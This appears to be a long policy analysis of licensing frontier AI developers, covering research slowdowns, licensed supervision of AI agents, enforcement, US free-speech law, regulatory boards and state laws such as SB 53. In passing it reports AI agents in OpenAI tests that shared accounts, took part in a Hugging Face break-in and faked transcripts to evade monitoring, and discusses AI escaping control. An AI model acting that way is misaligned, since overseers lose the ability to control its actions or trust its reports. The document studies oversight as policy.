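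The result is very different if every piece of AI work needs a human supervisor and the supervisors are already fully occupied. Losing 20% of them would then idle 20% of the agents. If the company gave the spare chips to its remaining projects, output would fall by 11% again. If those chips sat idle too, *L* and *C* would both fall by 20%, and so would output.

| How AI work relates to human staff | Loss from a 20% cut in human staff | Time needed for what used to take 12 months |
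|---|---|---|
| AI does none of the research | 11% | 13.4 months |
| AI supplies 80% of labor and can replace people | 2% | 12.2 months |
| All AI work needs supervision, and unsupervised chips sit idle | 20% | 15 months |

The same license could therefore delay a company by about a week a year if its AI agents replace its staff, or about three months if the agents depend on the staff.

### Do AI agents still need people?

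If agents could fully replace people, a company in the 80% case could dismiss every human researcher and lose only 11% of its output. No frontier company seems to be in that position yet. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that parts of the research were becoming automated but people remained involved.

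*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that AI completed 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind as of September, but only 11.9% of requests to merge new code were fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people still had to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts.

A change counted as "fully autonomous" if a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. One that took three short prompts would therefore count as needing human help, just like one that took a researcher a week. The figure shows how often people are involved, but little about how much of the work they do.

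A rough estimate is still possible if we assume that all changes are equally important and that the people who steer them have no time to spare. A 20% cut in staff would then remove a fifth of the 88% of work that needs people and none of the remaining 12%, leaving about 82% of the labor. Output would fall by about 9% if the company could move its chips to other work, and by about 18% if it could not. DeepMind was therefore probably much closer to depending on its staff than to replacing them in the autumn of 2026.

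That could change quickly. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025, and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers reviewed the code, so these figures are a better measure of how much code AI writes than of how independently it works.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with the October report. A partial explanation is that Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that assists scientists as they design, train and debug new models, and an assistant can be very useful without being able to work alone.

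Huxiu uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to explain why automating coding may not speed up research by the same amount. Under this rule, the steps that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

How much licensing would slow AI development depends on what projects spend most of their time waiting for. If they mostly wait for researchers to interpret results, a license that reduced the number of researchers would slow them a lot. But training a large model takes months and building a data center takes years. Having fewer researchers would barely slow a company that mostly waited for those.

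Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Researchers find those algorithms, so losing researchers should slow AI more than it would if companies advanced mainly by training larger models on more chips. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and licensing researchers would not reduce the number of chips a company has.

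### When an AI agent does licensed work

An AI agent cannot usefully hold an occupational license. It has no career to lose and no savings to pay damages from, so the threats meant to make license holders careful would not work on it.

A law that required every "person" who trains a model to hold a license might not cover AI agents, so a company could avoid the rules by giving agents the work that requires a license. Stricter rules for human developers would give companies more reason to automate their jobs, and so would speed up the shift of AI research from people to AI.

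Legislators could close this gap by treating an agent as a tool, so that the developer who starts it is responsible for whatever it does. That seems reasonable when the agent tidies a few files while the developer watches, but it is harder to defend when the agent works alone for a week and produces thousands of lines of code the developer has never read.

They could instead treat agents like unlicensed staff who work under a licensed engineer's "responsible charge" in the NCEES draft. NSPE already wants people who oversee safety-critical AI systems to meet licensing standards. A similar rule for frontier AI could allow agents to do research only under a license holder who understands the work and can stop it.

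Such a rule would have little effect at first and a much larger one later. A company with 100 license holders, each able to properly supervise 10 agent projects a week, could run 1,000 projects a week. If its agents could otherwise complete 1,100, the rule would prevent 9% of them. If next year's agents could complete 5,000, it would prevent 80%. At DeepMind, the rule might have changed fairly little in September 2026, because people were already involved in most of the work.

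This timing suits people who worry about loss of control, since the limit would tighten as agents became able to work alone. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain alignment still is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a spectrum from AI models writing code to filter data, which companies have allowed for years, to models building their own successors without any human understanding the process. Amodei wants a principled way to draw a line between these extremes. Licensed supervision would draw it at the amount of research that qualified people can follow.

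It would also make the entry exam much more important. In the example, each license holder makes 10 projects possible, so a company that could not find enough license holders would have to leave agents idle. It would hire and train as many as it could, and would probably lobby for an easier exam.

Supervisors would also be under pressure to work faster. If 100 supervisors each work 40 hours a week, they have four hours for each project at 1,000 projects a week, but only 48 minutes at 5,000. A company that limited their workload would lose a great deal of output, and a supervisor with 48 minutes might approve work without checking the part that mattered, as the licensed engineers did at the Hyatt Regency. Many would ask other AI systems to do the checking, as METR's investigators had to when they faced more transcripts than they could read, and would then be vouching for the AI monitor instead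 of for work they had checked themselves.

A board could limit how many projects each license holder supervised and inspect a sample of the approvals. It would need information from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some of the right statistics, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee agents' actions. But limiting workloads would not help once the agents understood the research better than their supervisors did, because a license holder could spend all week on one project and still miss a subtle flaw or a deliberate deception.

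### How much time would a delay buy?

Anthropic's own slowdown gives a rough sense of scale. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

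The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, so when pretraining starts, the company can use what it has learned in the meantime.

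The waiting periods do more, because they keep the best models out of research and apply again to each new model.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that a wait causes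 so little delay because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates suggest that how much a license slows development depends heavily on which decision needs sign-off. A license holder who withheld approval of a pretraining run for six weeks might delay dangerous capabilities by less than three days. One who spent two weeks checking each finished model before letting it do research could delay them by several weeks. The later check would also be better informed, because there would be a model to test.

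Neither comes close to the extra "year or two" that Gould and Bostock say Amodei originally hoped to gain. A license that only reduced the workforce would also struggle to delay development that long. A company that lost 11% of its output would need about six extra weeks to do a year's research, so it would take more than eight years to fall one year behind schedule. With a 2% loss, it would take almost 50 years.

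Governments that want to slow AI down could do so more directly by restricting the computing power that companies use for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that reduces the share of its chips working on new capabilities from 66% to 20%. If its staff stayed the same, the simple model predicts that it would lose about 45% of its research output, compared with 11% under a license that removed a fifth of all labor. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research. Dean and Larsen think auditors could measure how a company divides its chips to within about 6%, even if it tried to cheat, but nobody has yet tested such an audit on a company with a strong reason to cheat.

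### Does slower progress make AI safer?

The main argument for slowing down is that dangerous capabilities are improving faster than the methods for controlling them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up. The AI employees who signed the July letter similarly wanted the option of more time to improve security and oversight, and the letter's website now lists 1,386 signers. Governments could also use the time, since a legislature may need a year or more to respond to something AI companies developed in a month.

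Some people think that modest delays are close to useless. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and insists that the driver has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. If Anthropic were six model generations away from an extremely dangerous model, six such waits would add up to 84 days.

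The extra time also helps only if somebody uses it well, and a general license for AI developers would slow safety researchers too. If a license reduced the output of both groups by 11%, no more safety research would be done before each advance in capabilities than without the license. Governments and the public would still have longer to prepare. A limit on computing power for capabilities research would work better because it would not slow safety researchers.

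A delay could also last until the safety work was ready. Kaplan describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which each company would promise not to train models past a certain level until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring them. The level would be measured by pretraining loss, which is roughly how well a model predicts text. Kaplan sees drawbacks in this measure, and it doesn't account for the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. But a company would at least have to reach the safety milestone before training past that level, whereas the delay from an exam would end when the results came out, regardless of what anyone had learned about safety by then.

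Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay could mean a great many deaths that AI would have prevented. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction at several percent would probably still accept the delay if it reduced that risk noticeably. But if licensing delayed AI without making it safer, there would be no reduction in risk to offset those deaths.

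The hardest objection is that licensing could help a less careful rival catch up. Suppose a careful American company is 12 months away from a dangerous capability and a careless foreign competitor is 15 months away. If licensing reduced the American company's research output by 11%, it would need about 13.5 months, and its lead would fall from three months to about a month and a half. A 20% reduction would eliminate the lead, while a 2% reduction would shorten it by about a week.

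A company could also use its lead by working at full speed until it had a model that worried it, then spending three months testing that model while its competitor was still behind. A license that slowed all research equally would use up some of that lead earlier, on ordinary work that might not need the extra time. This is another reason to require sign-off on a few dangerous decisions and leave most research alone.

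Competition within the United States is less of a problem for a licensing law than for a voluntary delay. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay gives OpenAI and Google a chance to gain on it, whereas a law would bind all three. Many industry leaders say they would welcome such coordination. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September appeal within a day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already opposed slowing down (Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026)). But a law might not slow everyone equally. A careless company might have its supervisors approve everything unread, and unless the board caught it, the rule would help it overtake a company that gave its supervisors time to understand what the agents were doing.

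Foreign competitors would not have to follow the law. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Sharma, who thinks slowing down is important, told Gosier that comparably powerful models are already coming out of China. Shengjia Zhao, one of the employees who signed the July letter, wrote that pacing would work only as an international effort and that a bad version could make things worse.

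Rivals may also need less computing power than many people assumed. Kaplan said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a group outside the agreement might train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

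Lifland accepts that the United States cannot slow down for years by itself, since its lead over China is much shorter than that. He concludes that the country should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei disagrees about the pause but also wants coordination with China on safety, along with continued export controls. They disagree partly about whether an American pause would persuade China's government to negotiate or help China catch up, which no one can know in advance.

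A license that reduced American companies' research by 2% would have little effect on their ability to compete with foreign companies, but a strict supervision rule would have a large effect, because it would put them further behind as agents improved. American companies might have to stop at 1,000 supervised projects a week while a foreign competitor with similar agents completed 5,000. The United States could ask other countries to adopt the same rule, but inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a person in another country had understood an agent's work than to count the chips in a data center.

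## Could a licensing law be enforced, and would courts allow it?

A government could probably enforce a licensing requirement for staff at a few frontier developers, because it knows which companies they are and the companies know whom they employ. It could not enforce one for everyone who can train a model. American courts would probably accept an entry exam and rules for dangerous tests, but not rules about what developers may publish or say. Regulatory capture may be the harder problem, since many of the people who understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it work for these companies or own shares in them.

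### Who would need a license?

A legislature could require a license to train any model, to work on a training run above a set amount of computation, or to have access to a frontier model's weights. Each of these rules gives odd results for some people.

| Person | License to train any model | License to work on a run above a threshold | License to have access to frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
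| Student who trains a small model for a class | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Open-source contributor who strips the safeguards from a published model | Needed | Not needed | Depends on whether published weights count |
| Data engineer who removes pathogen research from a frontier model's training data | Probably not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Executive who orders a launch over a tester's objection | Not needed | Probably not needed | Not needed |
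| Contractor abroad who fixes faults in a frontier training run | Needed, if the law applies abroad | Needed, if the law applies abroad | Needed, if the law applies abroad and the job requires the weights |

The first definition is much too broad because it would make ordinary homework an offense. Yet it probably misses the data engineer, whose mistakes could leave a model able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The definition would also burden outside researchers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that much of the knowledge about large models comes from research and open-source work.

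A computing threshold would exempt the student and cover the data engineer. But it would not cover the open-source contributor, because stripping the safeguards from a published model takes far less computation than training it did. Thresholds also go out of date. One set at 10^26 operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The third definition suits the risk of theft, and a company can easily apply it to a contractor abroad by denying them a login. But it also covers technicians who maintain the storage and make no decisions about the model. The law would also have to exclude published weights, or anyone who downloaded a powerful open model would commit an offense.

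All three definitions might miss the people who ran the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They were testing models, not training them, and a tester can send instructions to a model without being able to copy its weights.

A better law would require a license for particular acts at a frontier developer, such as starting or changing a large training run, giving a model tools in a dangerous test, copying its weights, or approving its release. That would cover testers and executives but leave open-source contributors to other laws, which seems unavoidable. The list of acts would need to be precise, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. If the law covered anyone "working on" a training run, for example, a volunteer who improves a free software library could not easily tell whether it applied to them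 when a company used that library.

### How would a board find unlicensed work?

Boards can find unlicensed dentists and surveyors through the advertisements they use to attract customers. AI developers don't advertise to the public, so a board would have to look for them through their employers.

The law could require a frontier developer to check a person's license before giving them an account that lets them perform the licensed acts. An auditor could then compare the company's list of accounts with the board's register. Enforcement would be much easier than in British Columbia, where the engineering regulator would have to search the whole software industry for people whose work counts as engineering.

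The audit would fail if staff shared accounts, as OpenAI's agents did, or if an unlicensed employee did the work and a licensed colleague took only the final step, so the auditor would also have to interview staff. If 20 of a company's 2,000 technical staff worked through somebody else's account, a random sample of 100 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. That person might lie, so the board would also need tips from colleagues.

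Data center owners could help the board find companies it did not know about. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 96 days on 30,000 chips. The owner of a data center would notice a customer that size and could report it. The report would name the customer, not the engineers, so inspectors would still have to visit the company to see who was doing the work. They would also have to establish that the company was using the chips for training and not to serve its own customers.

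### Kapoor and Narayanan's objection

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the idea of letting only licensed companies build state-of-the-art AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, they argue that malicious developers would ignore the law, so a government would have to monitor data centers. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor more of them and would need unprecedented cooperation from other countries.

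Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would buy "a few years of time" at most, because training costs can fall quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image recognition system to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper. If frontier models followed that trend, a run that costs $440 million today would cost $10 million in seven years. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of its time, took 384 chips and 60 days to train. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the lowest price Kapoor and Narayanan cite, that comes to about $800,000.

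They also think it would make AI more dangerous by leaving fewer companies in the market. If thousands of apps relied on one model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant whom the model rated poorly might get rejected everywhere. The few remaining companies would have great influence over what people could say to chatbots and what opinions the chatbots gave in reply. These companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who knew too little.

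The argument about concentration applies mostly to licenses for companies or models. A license for people doesn't limit how many companies may build AI, although it could burden startups that have few license holders. The argument about surveillance applies only partly, because a board can check the staff of known companies without watching every data center. But a personal license is as useless as the other kinds against a criminal who ignores it. Kapoor and Narayanan's point that the know-how is already widespread is an even stronger objection to licensing people, because engineers who lose their licenses still have that know-how.

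Supporters can reply that very few companies do frontier work. Falcon was cheap because it was not at the frontier, where costs are far higher. New dangers will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most, so a license could cover the people who encounter them first, even if others can copy the models cheaply later.

This reply is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. If the first AI able to escape human control is the most dangerous one, it matters a great deal who builds it. But if a model can help a terrorist make a weapon, having careful engineers at the first company to build one will not stop a careless group from building another three years later. Those three years could still be valuable, because they might cover the most dangerous period if Joe Benton is right about how soon AI will outsmart people.

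### Is building a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and developers' work includes writing code and papers. The main precedent on code is a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. Federal law treated such programs like weapons and required a license to export them. Bernstein argued that the license requirement stopped him from teaching or publishing his work, and a district court ruled that his software was speech.

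*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that on appeal the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people don't normally read. It concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. The question remains open because *Bernstein* never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind future courts.

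A license to start a large training run would mostly regulate what people do with machines, so it should be fairly safe in court. A rule that developers need permission to publish a new training method would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher studied a similar idea, in which the government would classify dangerous AI research as it does nuclear secrets. They think courts would treat this as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. The government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to prove this for instructions that would let anyone build a weapon, but probably not for a general method that makes training 5% cheaper.

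Sharma's exemption for research would avoid most of this trouble, but it would also exempt dangerous experiments. A legislature could instead require a license to run a dangerous experiment but not to write about it. It could probably restrict the release of weights too. Mark and Scher think a government approval system with enough procedural safeguards would probably survive even if a court decided that weights were speech.

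### Regulating what professionals do and what they say

For years, many American courts gave less protection to what professionals said at work, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2018 in *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required certain clinics that opposed abortion to post notices telling patients that the state paid for abortions. The Court held that speech does not lose its protection because a professional is speaking. It recognized easier tests, however, for rules that require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and for rules that regulate conduct and only incidentally affect speech.

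In another case that year, a federal court ruled that Oregon could not forbid Mats Järlström to call himself an engineer. He had sent the state's engineering board a new formula he had worked out for how long traffic lights should stay yellow. The board fined him $500 for practicing engineering without a license, partly because he had used the title. A law that only reserved the title "AI engineer" would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States, and would do little for safety.

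Michael Jones had less success challenging North Carolina's licensing requirement for surveyors. He photographed land in the state with a drone and joined the images into detailed maps. According to the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented him, he never claimed to mark legal boundaries. The state's surveying board still told him to stop or face civil and even criminal action. The Fourth Circuit upheld the requirement in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (2024). It applied a relaxed test because it considered the requirement a rule about professional conduct "that only incidentally impacts speech", as quoted in Techdirt's *4th Circuit Says Using Drones To Photograph Property Isn’t Protected*.

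AI developers could argue that a model, like a map, is information made from other information. They would probably lose in the Fourth Circuit, as Jones did. They might do better in the Fifth Circuit, which allowed a mapping company to challenge Mississippi's surveying rules on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's appeal in 2026.

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a closely related case, *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, said this violated her freedom of speech. The Court ruled eight to one that the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough. It reasoned that the law favored one viewpoint, because counselors could support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. It also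 held that calling her speech "treatment" did not turn it into conduct.

Two of the eight, Justices Kagan and Sotomayor, thought a law that restricted a topic without taking sides would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that Colorado was regulating medical care that is delivered through speech. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect cases well beyond conversion therapy. *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, also in Bloomberg Law, warns that the ruling could endanger any professional standard that a lawyer can plausibly describe as a limit on speech.

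A lawyer could make the same argument for AI developers, since they spend their days writing. But Chiles's words affected her client only if the client heard and understood them, while an engineer's command can start 30,000 chips running without anyone reading it. The ruling also leaves room for entry exams, since the U.S. Supreme Court noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications, not their points of view.

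| Rule for licensed AI developers | How a court would probably see it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an exam before starting a large training run | A qualification | Upheld |
| Keep a monitor running during dangerous tests | A rule about conduct | Upheld |
| Tell customers which safety tests a model failed | A required disclosure | Upheld if factual and uncontroversial |
| Get permission before publishing a training method | A prior restraint | Struck down unless the danger is immediate |
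| Do not tell the public that AI risks are exaggerated | Discrimination against a viewpoint | Struck down |

The last rule would be no more likely to survive a court challenge if it banned developers from saying that AI could kill everyone. A board could still punish someone for approving a dangerous run, because the approval starts the run. It could also punish someone for a fraudulent safety report.

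The Court also contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. An AI board would have to act before any injury, so it would do best to write rules about acts, such as skipping a test. Sharma's standards against biased or manipulative products might be harder to defend in court, because they could require judgments about what a model should say.

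### State or federal law

States issue most American licenses, and California could start with the frontier developers based there. According to Carollo and colleagues, about a quarter of the occupations they studied were first regulated in California, New York or Texas, and licensing laws then tended to spread to nearby states. Until other states passed similar laws, companies could move the work elsewhere.

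Congress could require licenses nationwide, but it would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court does not let agencies claim powers of great economic or political importance without clear permission from Congress. Mark and Scher warn that federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could reduce the delay by letting the licensing agency issue temporary rules after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

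The Constitution also requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's livelihood. The hearings and appeals in the NCEES draft would probably satisfy this. If a board needed to stop a dangerous run immediately, it could suspend a license first and hold the hearing soon afterward, as medical boards can in emergencies.

Free speech would be less of an obstacle in Britain, where judges can declare that a statute violates human rights but cannot strike it down. European Union countries can create licensed professions, but a 2018 directive requires them to show that a new restriction is proportionate and that a milder rule, such as certification or rules for companies, would not be enough. American legislatures often create licenses without explaining why milder rules would not work.

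### Where licensing laws come from

Wright surveyed 15,000 statutes for *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War* and found that early American governments required licenses in the modern sense only for doctors, lawyers and ship pilots. Most other occupational "licenses" were a kind of tax, or a control on work that legislators considered sinful or diplomatically sensitive. The Heritage Foundation's *A Brief History of Occupational Licensing* reports that by the last quarter of the nineteenth century, more than half the states licensed physicians, dentists or pharmacists.

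Economists have long disagreed about whether licensing laws protect the public or the workers who already hold the jobs. Carollo and colleagues find evidence of both. States were more likely to license complex occupations in which a mistake could seriously harm a customer, and usually licensed them earlier. But they also acted when workers organized. Across nine major occupations, which employ about a fifth of licensed workers today, the chance that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a state professional association was founded.

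During the great wave of European immigration, states were also more likely to regulate occupations in which many immigrants competed with existing workers. Carollo and colleagues conclude that a license can serve a real public need and still end up stricter than it should be, because the workers it protects from competition lobby for stricter rules.

AI development would score highly for complexity and the harm its mistakes can do. No strong professional association has demanded a license for it, and the Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers. That may be a sign that calls for licensing are not self-interested, but this could change if AI agents begin to replace developers. Developers would then have the same reason to want protection that workers once had when immigrants arrived. A rule requiring licensed people to supervise every agent might reduce the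 danger of losing control of AI and also save developers' jobs. The public would find it hard to tell which purpose had shaped the rule's details.

### The dentists of North Carolina

In the 2000s, beauty salons and kiosks in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state dental board, where six of the eight members were practicing dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and others to stop, and many did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused the board of illegally shutting out competitors.

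State governments are generally immune from federal antitrust law, and North Carolina's dental board argued that it shared this immunity. The Supreme Court disagreed in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. State officials with no stake in the market must be able to review and reject the board's decisions.

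Sharma sees this ruling as a basis for vigorous FTC action against a captured board. But the ruling concerns state boards, and Sharma wants a federal one. Antitrust law generally does not apply to federal agencies, so the FTC might have no case.

The ruling also covers only capture in which a board is too hard on outsiders. An AI board might be too easy on the companies it knows best. It could let license holders approve training runs after a brief look at the results, or accept a weak monitor because every company already used one. Antitrust law would do little about that, since the board would not be shutting out any competitor.

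Sharma proposes remedies for leniency. State medical boards are short of staff and money, so Sharma wants the government to fund the AI board properly. The government should also let the public see how the board handles discipline, and choose public members who have a particular interest in enforcing the standards. Sharma also suggests a separate enforcement agency. Accounting offers a precedent, because the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards.

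Sharma also warns against letting a profession get its standards written into statute. In Sharma's account, doctors invited state legislatures to take control of medical standards to keep insurers from doing so. The legislatures wrote guidelines into law that soon went out of date and that injured patients could not challenge. They also capped damages, which weakened the incentive to be careful. AI companies could ask for a similar law, such as one declaring that any engineer who followed a 2026 checklist was not negligent.

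### Who could sit on the board?

A board needs members who can tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. Engineers at frontier developers know the most about this, but they would be judging their colleagues, their employers or their employers' rivals.

Suppose a board has three engineers from frontier developers, three engineers who don't practice, and three members of the public. It hears a case against an engineer at one of the companies, and the member from that company steps aside. Revoking the license takes five of the remaining eight votes, so four members can block it. If the other two company engineers oppose revocation because they fear a strict ruling would later bind them too, they need to persuade only two more members. Sharma's suggestion of equal numbers of practicing and non-practicing engineers would prevent company engineers from winning every vote, but it would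 not prevent them from blocking a revocation with two other members' support.

Former employees may also have a financial stake. Someone who left with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a decision to stop a training run cut the company's value by 5%. The law could require members to sell their shares, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. A blind trust would not help much either, because members would know which company's shares they had put into it.

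Every other source of experts has a drawback. Professors may depend on AI companies for research money or computing power, and retired engineers' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Evaluators at groups like METR know how to investigate a dangerous test, but they need the companies to give them access. People who resigned over safety, such as Jacob Coxon, have recent experience and have shown some independence, but any company they voted against would accuse them of having made up their minds in advance.

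A full-time board might be the best compromise. Its members would give up their shares and jobs, and agree not to work for an AI company for a couple of years after leaving. Engineers from the companies could advise the board but not vote. If seven members each earned $550,000, about what Anthropic reportedly offers a mid-level engineer, their salaries would come to $3.85 million a year. Frontier developers could easily pay that through a compulsory levy. The law would have to set the amount so that developers could not reduce it after a decision they disliked.

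Some good candidates would still refuse, because two years is a long time to be away from frontier AI. Those who accepted would know a little less about the newest models each month and rely more on the companies' engineers to tell them which tests were dangerous.

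## Would it be better to license companies, or only a few key people?

A company decides how much computing power to spend on safety tests, when to release a model, and whether to delay a release because of a warning. Licensing the company would affect those decisions more directly than licensing all its developers, many of whom don't make them. A third option is to license only the few people whose approval a company needs before it does something dangerous. Nuclear power, medicine manufacturing and British banking all work roughly this way, and companies in all three also need permission to operate.

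### What a company license could require

Anderljung and colleagues set out an early version of the idea in 2023. They doubted that AI companies would regulate themselves well enough, and thought governments would need ways to set and enforce safety standards and to see what developers were doing. One enforcement option was to require a license to release a frontier model, and potentially to develop one. At a minimum, companies under the standards would have to test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine the model, and base the decision to release it on the results. They would also have to repeat the assessment if they learned something important after release.

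In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) describes how each stage of the work could require its own license. Microsoft might need one for the data center, while OpenAI might need a second to train a model there and a third to release it. The conditions could include secure hardware, limits on who can reach the model's weights, regular tests during training, and monitoring after release. Smith warns that licensing only the release would come too late if a foreign government had already stolen the model from a badly protected data center.

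Yoshua Bengio has also moved toward this approach. In 2023 he wanted individual computer scientists to get ethical training and certification. On September 23, 2026, he told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should need a license, like other critical technologies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*. He also called for compulsory liability insurance and reports of all security incidents. An insurer would have a financial reason to inspect a company before anything went wrong, although no insurer could pay for the worst disasters.

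If a safety test would delay a launch by six weeks, an engineer who thinks the test is necessary has to persuade a manager, who has to persuade an executive with a deadline. But if the company's license requires the test before launch, the executive plans for those six weeks from the start. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed staff concerns about loosely supervised tests because they didn't want to delay releases. A company license that required supervision would have given them a reason to address those concerns, since ignoring them could have blocked the release.

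But the regulator would have to be willing to use its power. If hospitals and banks depended on a company's models, revoking its license could do so much damage that nobody would believe the threat. A more credible penalty would suspend permission to train new models while customers kept using the old ones. The regulator would also have to understand what it was regulating. Smith thinks it would need its own technical staff, enough computing power to run experiments, and the freedom to act quickly, which would be demanding for a new government agency.

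### What state law already requires

American frontier developers already have some legal duties, but no state makes them get permission before they train or release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires them to publish their plans and report incidents. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025).

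Those larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights, and reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

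The company writes the framework itself, so a careless company can meet it by promising very little. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to produce it. The agents faked some of their transcripts, so lawyers could argue over whether this provision applied.

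New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places similar duties on developers of the same size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law takes effect the same day, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modeled on the other two.

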